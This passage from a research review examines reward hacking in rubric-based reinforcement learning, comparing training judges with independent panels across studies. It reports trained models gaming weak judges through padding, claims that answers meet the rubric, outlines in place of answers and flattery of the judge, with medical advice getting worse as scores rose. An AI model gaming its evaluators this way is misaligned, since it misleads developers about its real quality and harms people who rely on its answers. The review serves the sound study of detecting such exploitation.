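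Choosing the auditor to suit the cue gave 88.4% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no auditor. This requires knowing which bias is present, and a developer checking a trained agent usually does not know which of the judge's errors the agent has learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and warn that differences of a few points may be noise.

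### How many points family preference could explain

In a comparison between unrelated models, the evidence suggests that family preference can add about 2 points to a score out of 100, or 3 to 8 points to a win rate. Depending on the judge, it may also add nothing or subtract a few points. A shift of a few points is enough to reorder a close ranking. In a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0 that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points.

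Much less of this bias should appear in a trained agent's gain over its base model, because both belong to the same family and a fixed bonus for both cancels out. Family preference can inflate the gain only if training makes the agent's text more like the judge's. If training took an agent all the way from a style unfamiliar to the judge to that of a closely related model, the inflation might reach the same 2 points of score or 3 to 8 points of win rate. DR Tulu's average score rose by 11.7 points, and a 2-point bias would account for about a sixth of a gain that size.

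These figures are averages over answers that nobody had optimized to please the judge, so the bias could be larger for an agent trained against one. Training can also exploit errors unrelated to style or model family. A judge that mistakes press releases for field studies will overrate an agent from any developer, and a second judge from the same family may understate the resulting damage. Most of the measurements come from short answers to chat prompts, where there are few sources to misrepresent. None of these studies compared an agent's scores before and after reinforcement learning against the judge under test.

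## Training runs rescored by an independent judge

Researchers can find out how much of a gain comes from the training judge's errors by saving a model's outputs and having a judge that took no part in training grade them against the same rubric. Any difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the judges. Several groups did this in 2026. The outside judge confirmed most of the improvement in some runs, but in others the model got worse for hundreds of steps while its reward kept rising.

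### Training under a weak judge and a strong judge

The most detailed experiment is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored the answers every 25 training steps.

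The researchers chose the two judges by testing candidates on the untrained model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority vote on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of its mistakes were giving credit that the panel refused, which it did on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. Developers still often use judges this weak because they are cheap.

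When GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, its scores and the panel's rose together. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Some of the gains under this weak judge therefore carried over to the panel's scores, although the paper says they "do not transfer". The panel scored the medical model about 0.11 higher at the end than at the start, but its improvement stopped about halfway through training, which was not apparent from the training judge's scores.

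The researchers also ran the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with its own questions and physician-written criteria. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (19% according to the paper's table of scores, although the paper's text has a quarter). The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. GPT-4.1, which graded this test, comes from the same developer as both training judges, so HealthBench is a more independent check on the rubrics than on the judges.

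### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from newly exploited mistakes, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

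Suppose the heat-pump rubric gives these results at two checkpoints, with each criterion either met or not met.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in the cold | 3 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Running costs compared | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Two field studies | 2 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
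| Local energy prices | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

The first criterion doesn't count, because the judge had already credited it at step 100. The other three criteria have a total weight of 7, and all three panel members reject only the one on field studies, which has a weight of 2. The rate is 2/7, or 29%. If a majority of the panel were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 4/7, or 57%. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious, as long as the panel is usually right.

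With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

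A rate of 65% means that 65% of the credit gained in the latest 25 steps was mistaken, not 65% of the model's whole score. The rate can also rise without the judge becoming easier to fool, because mistaken credit makes up more of the new credit once a model stops making real improvements. Even so, most of the credit that the medical model was still gaining late in training was for things that no panel judge could find in its answers.

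### What the training judges got wrong

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence reason for each case, and a smaller GPT model sorted the reasons. They fell into three groups of similar size, shown here with examples from the heat-pump rubric:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The rubric asks for a cost comparison with gas and with plain electric heating, and the judge gives full credit for gas alone.
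- **Implied content (34.6%).** The report says that heat pumps suit mild winters best, and the judge credits it with explaining how efficiency falls in the cold.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The rubric asks for field studies, and the judge accepts press releases on the same subject.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The paper concludes that the mistakes reflect the general difficulty of checking rubrics. That may be right, but the judges may also make similar mistakes because both are OpenAI models. In either case, evaluating with GPT-OSS-120B would remove most of the credit that GPT-4o-mini gives wrongly, but some mistakes of the same kind would remain.

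### Finding the turning point without a panel

Using three frontier models to judge every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. To compute this measure, which they call the self-internalization gap, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then take the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric in the prompt, and subtract the average it assigns with the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

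In all four runs, the self-internalization gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap peaked in mid-training, near the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or close to the end. The researchers also tested the three policy sizes on medical questions. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

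A developer can use this to decide when to stop training, but not to measure how much of the reported gain is false. It also relies on the rubric being sound, and in the same study, judges working without the rubric preferred the base model's answers even to those of the model trained with the strong judge.

### Planting a known bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes reward hacking easier to study by adding a known bias to the reward. One Qwen3.5-27B judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds one irrelevant feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the combined reward, while the researchers track the rubric score separately. The rubric score excludes the planted bias but still reflects Qwen's own biases.

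The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time, in training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They defined the start of reward hacking as the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because that step depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

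| Planted preference | Start on VerInstruct | Start on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Praise of the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably so rare in that kind of answer that the policy hardly ever produced it and so never learned that it increased the reward. Longer training might have changed this. Where hacking occurred, it started sooner for features that already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps on VerInstruct, the odds of finding the favoured words in a successful answer were 1.09 times the odds in an unsuccessful one. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, so real improvement initially made self-praise less likely.

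Once the policy had found a feature, it usually exploited it quickly. The feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every hacked run except the one with the fixed layout. That layout was harder for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked directly, the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage varied a lot between biases. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with the bias towards specific words and 43.2 with the bias towards blessings, both slightly above its score before training. With the self-praise bias, its score fell to 36.1.

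A second judge's scores did not always reveal a decline in performance. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, the model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The two benchmarks measure different skills, but the researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the habits the model had developed in training.

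The paper also tested whether an AI agent could tell from the training logs when hacking began, without seeing the separate rubric score. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of those runs. These results are encouraging, but a single planted bias is probably easier to spot than the mixture of smaller biases in an ordinary judge.

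### When the two scores part

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, without deliberately introducing a bias. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same test answers. The medical models were tested on the hardest part of HealthBench, and the science models on ResearchQA questions that had not appeared in training.

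For the 8-billion-parameter medical model, scores from both GPT-4o-mini and Claude rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in strictness would not explain this 15-point increase, although Claude may be the stricter judge. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

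By then, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the science criteria and Claude accepted 46.0%. Of all the science criteria, 43.4% were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude, and 0.1% were accepted by Claude but rejected by GPT-4o-mini. The science answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit, so quirks in Claude's grading probably don't explain the whole fall in the scores it gave.

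The paper's remedy is to leave randomly chosen criteria out of the reward at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion is not rewarded every time. The table gives the averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: gap between judges | Science: Claude's score | Science: gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
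| About half the criteria dropped | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria closed 1.9 points of the medical gap and 7.7 points of the science gap. Even if the original 29-point medical gap came entirely from differences in strictness, dropping criteria removed only about a sixth of what training had added to it. Peak scores hardly changed, so the main benefit was a slower decline. Claude's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. A version that drops near-duplicate criteria together raised Claude's average score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these comparisons are based on single training runs. For the smallest medical model, dropping half the criteria slightly widened the gap.

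Having judges reason before they score also helps, but does not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small reasoning Qwen3-1.7B judges with similar non-reasoning ones, and rescored the trained policies with GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained under the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher rewards while their GPT-OSS-120B scores fell very low. Policies trained under the reasoning judges had GPT-OSS-120B scores that peaked higher and then fell less.

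### The same judge with stricter instructions

A judge may be able to detect a trick if told what to look for. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. In the first, the model imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric and learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which could still see it. Both models then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

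After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, 75.2% of the imitation-trained model's answers included claims that they were correct or met the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's answers. One answer from the imitation-trained model included claims that it had derived a physics formula and met the rubric criteria, and it received full marks.

Wang and colleagues had the original judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the answers that contained such phrases. They told it to ignore claims of this kind and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. The imitation-trained model's average score fell by more than half, from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts under these better instructions, and very little from a later check that its quotations were real.

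The distilled model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the regrading could not have lowered it by much. It covered only the 1.7% of the model's answers that contained the suspicious phrases, and the rest kept their original scores. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a set of held-out questions under similar instructions. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it gave the distilled model 0.829 and the imitation-trained model 0.815, a far smaller difference. GPT-4o-mini is also the judge that proved easy to exploit in the Scale AI experiments.

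Removing any mention of maximizing the score from the teacher's instructions closed off one trick, but reinforcement learning then taught the imitation-trained model another, which was to write outlines telling the reader what an answer should contain. Regrading these outlines cut the model's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### Runs whose gains survived

Independent judges confirmed much more of the improvement in other training runs. *How2Everything* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models to write how-to instructions. The training judge and two outside judges scored each model before and after training. The table gives the gains in points out of 100.

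| Model | Training judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

On average, the outside judges found about four fifths of the gain the training judge reported. Some of the missing fifth may reflect differences in how the judges use the scale rather than false credit. Gemini, for example, gave much lower scores throughout, but its gains were larger than the training judge's as a percentage of the starting score. These models trained for 1,000 steps, longer than the *Rubric Dropout* runs that collapsed within 600, so training length alone cannot explain why some gains survive.

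*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller gain and a rougher check. Scores from Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the training reward, rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Scores from GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.772 to 0.795, about three fifths as much. But GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the judge. The researchers had also picked the best-scoring checkpoint after seeing Gemini's results, which tends to inflate the gain in Gemini's scores.

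Changing the judge can also show whether models score higher when the test judge comes from the same family as their training judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same saved answers to 3,931 HealthBench prompts. GLM gave every model a lower score, but the drop varied with the training judge. The model trained under GPT-4o lost 5.1 points and the one trained under GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1, while models trained under single judges from DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini lost between 0.7 and 2.0. The GPT-trained models therefore had an average advantage of about 3 points when a GPT model graded them. This is close to the 2 points of family preference measured between unrelated models, but it comes from only two GPT-trained models, and the comparison includes no base model.

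Several other papers report that a new judge left the order of the systems unchanged:

- *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained Qwen models against GPT-5.4, and two outside judges still preferred the trained models to the base model on every benchmark.
- *PRISM* (2026) trained a model to report another model's instructions from its internal activations, with a Gemma judge supplying the reward. GPT-5.5 kept the same ranking but found somewhat less coverage and more hallucination.
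- *ActReview* (2026) trained a model to write peer reviews with rewards from GPT-5.4. Claude and human annotators also preferred its reviews to those of three other systems.

An unchanged ranking under an independent judge is weaker evidence for the reported improvement than a gain of similar size, because the trained model can still rank above the base model even if most of its reported lead disappears.

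### How independent were the judges in the expert-guided study?

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The reward combined a judge's score on this rubric with an automatic measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer. A separate model that stayed fixed during training wrote the final answers from the passages the search found.

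Two judges that had not supplied the reward, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, rated the final answers. Their average score was 0.743 when the reward used only the retrieval measure and up to 0.755 when it also used the rubric. With more retrieved passages, adding the rubric raised the score from 0.753 to 0.762. Both judges gave higher scores to every rubric-trained version. These gains of about 0.01 are consistent, but they compare two kinds of training and don't show how much either improved on the untrained model.

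The judges were independent in some useful ways, since they did not see the rubric and had a reference answer to check against. Bansal and colleagues say that Mistral-7B comes from a different family than the training judge, but they don't name the training judge, so readers cannot check this. The average spread between the two judges' scores for each question was about 12%, but they treat this figure as the rate at which the judges disagreed and take it as a sign that the judges scored independently. Mistral-7B's scores were 0.21 higher on average, which would produce a spread of nearly 0.11 even if the judges ranked every answer identically.

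A more important reason the gains survived may be that the trained model never wrote the text the judges read. It could influence their scores only by finding different passages, not by learning to flatter them or pad an answer. A research agent that writes its own report has far more ways to exploit a judge.

### Judges checking judges

All of these experiments treat one model's verdicts as better than another's. The Scale AI researchers tested this assumption by comparing their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. GPT-4o-mini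 scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore partly reflect disagreements between equally good judges, in which experts would sometimes agree with the training judge. The evidence of exploitation is stronger for GPT-4o-mini, which agreed less with the experts and whose exploitation rate rose during training. But the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained models. Nobody checked whether the panel still agrees with experts on the answers that matter most here, those from models trained to satisfy a judge.

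Applying these results to research agents also requires extrapolation, because most of the models answered questions without searching. An agent that searches can misreport a source or cite a page that doesn't support its claim, and a judge that reads only the report may miss both errors, which could make the inflation larger. But access to good sources also gives an agent more ways to make real improvements, which could make the inflation smaller.

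The closest test on a working agent is *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which improved the agent's prompts without changing the model's weights. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 under the original judges and 0.129 under Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another model family. Rewriting prompts gives a system much less opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. None of these studies had a second judge use the training rubric to grade a deep-research agent's reports from before and after reinforcement learning.

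## When a new judge does not help: shared rubrics and shared weaknesses

An evaluation with a new judge is still circular if both judges use the same incomplete rubric, such as the one that omits the purchase price in the heat-pump example, or if the same trick works on both.

### One panel, with and without the rubric

The clearest evidence about shared rubrics comes from the medical model that Scale AI trained with its strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. That run had gone well by the reference panel's scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* then compares the trained model's answers with the base model's on 500 medical questions, using the same panel. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not.

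On 432 of the questions, a majority of the panel had a clear preference both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those (70%), the panel chose the trained model when judging with the rubric and the base model when judging without it.

In the comparison without the rubric, each judge saw the two answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows the panel's average ratings, with changes calculated before rounding.

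| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training improved only completeness, which is also what the rubrics mostly rewarded. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what a judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

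The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. On a given question, checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to write longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so these checkpoints seem to have made more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall.

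Training with a better judge made the drop in ratings smaller. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by about 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and about 1 point after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. When judging without the rubric, the judges did not prefer any of the trained models to its base model.

The rubric-free verdicts could be wrong too. They come from the same three models, with instructions to count false claims and mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong. These instructions made the judges especially sensitive to the kind of answer that the training had produced. An expert might value some of the added material more than the judges did.

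The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench. Of 718 questions with clear verdicts, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the base model on 57% without it. The overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24. The researchers link the weaker effect to the more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. That could explain why verdicts with the rubric were less lopsided, but not why ratings without it fell less, because those judges never saw the rubric. A likelier reason is that the model's answers to these questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

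### Better coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar conflict between two sets of criteria applied by the same judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection that also supplied Scale AI's rubrics. Doubao-mini provided the reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another developer, did the main evaluation. The results are averages over three training runs.

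The evaluation used two kinds of HealthBench criteria. The first kind is specific to each question, much like the long checklists used in training. The researchers call the score on these criteria "coverage". The second kind is a set of 34 criteria on which physicians had reached consensus, and the researchers kept these out of training. These criteria test whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

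Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physician criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the physician score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter runs with more checkpoints, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps, where the physician score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9. It reached 23.8 by step 300. Stopping training when an outside judge's score peaks, which limits the damage from a weak judge, would have come too late here.

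One test question was simply "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One of these is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers also scored the answers with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge.

| Evaluation judge | Coverage, before and after | Physician criteria, before and after |
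|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |

Replacing Doubao-lite with DeepSeek, an unrelated judge, cut the gain in coverage from 17.7 points to 5.5. Some of that difference may reflect how strictly each judge grades, but training also widened the disagreement between them. Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of the physician criteria before training, and 44% to 46% afterwards. Replacing the judge therefore removed part of the inflation, but a developer who reported only coverage would still have announced an improvement, because only the change of criteria revealed the loss.

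*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that a model can gain on one part of HealthBench while doing much worse on another. This also weakens one piece of evidence that the medical model in Scale AI's runs improved, namely the rise in its HealthBench scores under the strong judge.

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but DeepSeek judged whether each answer met them. On HealthBench's set of physician-labelled examples, DeepSeek's agreement with physicians was 0.62 (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect), close to the average physician's 0.65. On the criteria for complex responses, DeepSeek's agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third developer, gave much lower scores, but they also fell steeply, from 33.7 to 14.4.

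### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. The researchers call this compensation. One of their training questions comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The table uses four of the 32 criteria in the question's rubric, with their real weights, but the two answers and the grouping are invented.

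| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 9 | Met | Met |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Not met | Met |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 7 | Not met | Met |
| **Weighted sum** | 34 | 19 (56%) | 24 (71%) |
| **Grouped score** | 34 | 19 (56%) | 15 (44%) |

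Answer B never says which symptoms need urgent care, but it wins under the weighted sum by repeating what the user said and mentioning whiplash. The grouped score puts the first two criteria in one group and the last two in another, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Answer B therefore earns none of the first group's 19 points, and answer A wins.

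Grouping also changes what the policy gains from getting better at one criterion. Under a weighted sum, a criterion always pays its own share of the total weight. Under grouping, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the payment is

payment = group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting every other criterion in the group

Suppose a group has two easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time each and a hard one that it meets 10% of the time. Meeting an easy criterion instead of missing it adds an average of only 9% of the group's share of the reward (0.9 × 0.1), because the answer usually fails the hard one. Meeting the hard criterion adds an average of 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Training therefore pushes the policy to improve on the medical decision that it usually gets wrong.

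The researchers could see the incentive for compensation before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Adding a risky, unnecessary test made almost no difference (+0.3). When the researchers grouped the same criteria in the reward without changing their wording, naming an item no longer raised it (−0.3).

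### Incomplete rubrics or additive scoring?

Scale AI's researchers attribute the harm to incomplete rubrics, which list much of what an answer should include and little of what it should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it mainly to the weighted sum, and tests this by retraining the 4-billion-parameter medical model with other rewards.

| Reward used in training | Physician criteria | Coverage |
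|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups plus the criterion on scope | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost on the physician criteria, or about a third. This is the strongest evidence against the weighted sum. Several other changes did not help. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but left the physician score at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving duplicates and formatting no weight left it at 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised the physician score to 49.3, but coverage was only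 28.4, so the model had learned little.

Asking the judge for one overall score recovered slightly more, 10.7 points, but this tests additive scoring less cleanly. A judge that gives an overall score can mark down a bloated answer even if no criterion mentions length, so it may fill some of the rubric's gaps. The rewritten groups also add content. Each ends with a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care, and most of the original checklists have no such condition.

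The table also contains evidence for the other explanation. Adding one criterion while keeping the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. Under this criterion, an answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it covers almost the same things as the physician criteria. For the same reason, the 8.2-point gain probably overstates what a developer could achieve without knowing how the test would work. Still, it shows that part of the harm came from something missing from the rubric.

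Scale AI's evidence on the cause is weaker, because its researchers never retrained a model with a more complete rubric. They showed that the gains were concentrated in presence criteria and accompanied by longer answers, evidence they describe as correlational. The two explanations are compatible, and both problems probably contributed. Even with both the rewritten groups and the extra criterion, the physician score was 11 points below that of the untrained model. One reason may be that the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise it.

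Other researchers have proposed different replacements for the weighted sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) proposes transforming each criterion's score before adding the scores together. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about a single underlying quality. Its method scored 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO across four sets of questions. That gain is in criteria met, so it does not show whether the answers improved in ways that the rubrics leave out.

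### Writing, dialogue and science

The damage found in medicine does not occur in every kind of task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, and had two judges, neither shown a rubric, compare each one with the untrained model. It also had DeepSeek score answers on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids padding and repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The percentages in the table exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

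| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on the general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model, and its score on the general criteria rose. Expert writers may not share the judges' preferences. The researchers could not explain the improvement, but they suggest that the writing models may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model overall, even though its answers had become more repetitive, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred it only narrowly.

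The judges disagreed on science. DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model's answer in 15 and the untrained model's in 151, with no stable preference in the other 134. When DeepSeek judged padding as a separate criterion, it passed at most 1% of the trained model's answers that it preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. Unlike GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the length.

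This disagreement matters for research agents because the science questions came from ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks used to test DR Tulu. Someone who wants a broad survey of the literature may prefer a longer answer. The rewritten groups that helped in medicine slightly lowered the ResearchQA score, from 62.9 with the weighted sum to 61.1, because the answers sometimes left out less common methods. Two capable judges can therefore disagree about whether training helped, and only people who need such reports can say which is right.

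The domains also differ in what their rubrics reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science, where the criteria often require a calculation or derivation. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four domains, by 10.8 points in science and 17.9 to 22.7 in the others. With only four domains, the researchers could not separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric's design.

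### Systems that know the evaluator's criteria

An agent trained on a rubric gradually learns what the evaluator rewards. Researchers who study search systems have tested a more direct version, in which the system uses the evaluator itself or is given its criteria. Some of these studies include human judgments, so they show how much of the increase in score people confirm.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, used the 60 best search systems from a 2024 track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search technology. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a language-model evaluator, had both graded how relevant each passage was to a query. Dietz and colleagues reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new rankings once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the human ones.

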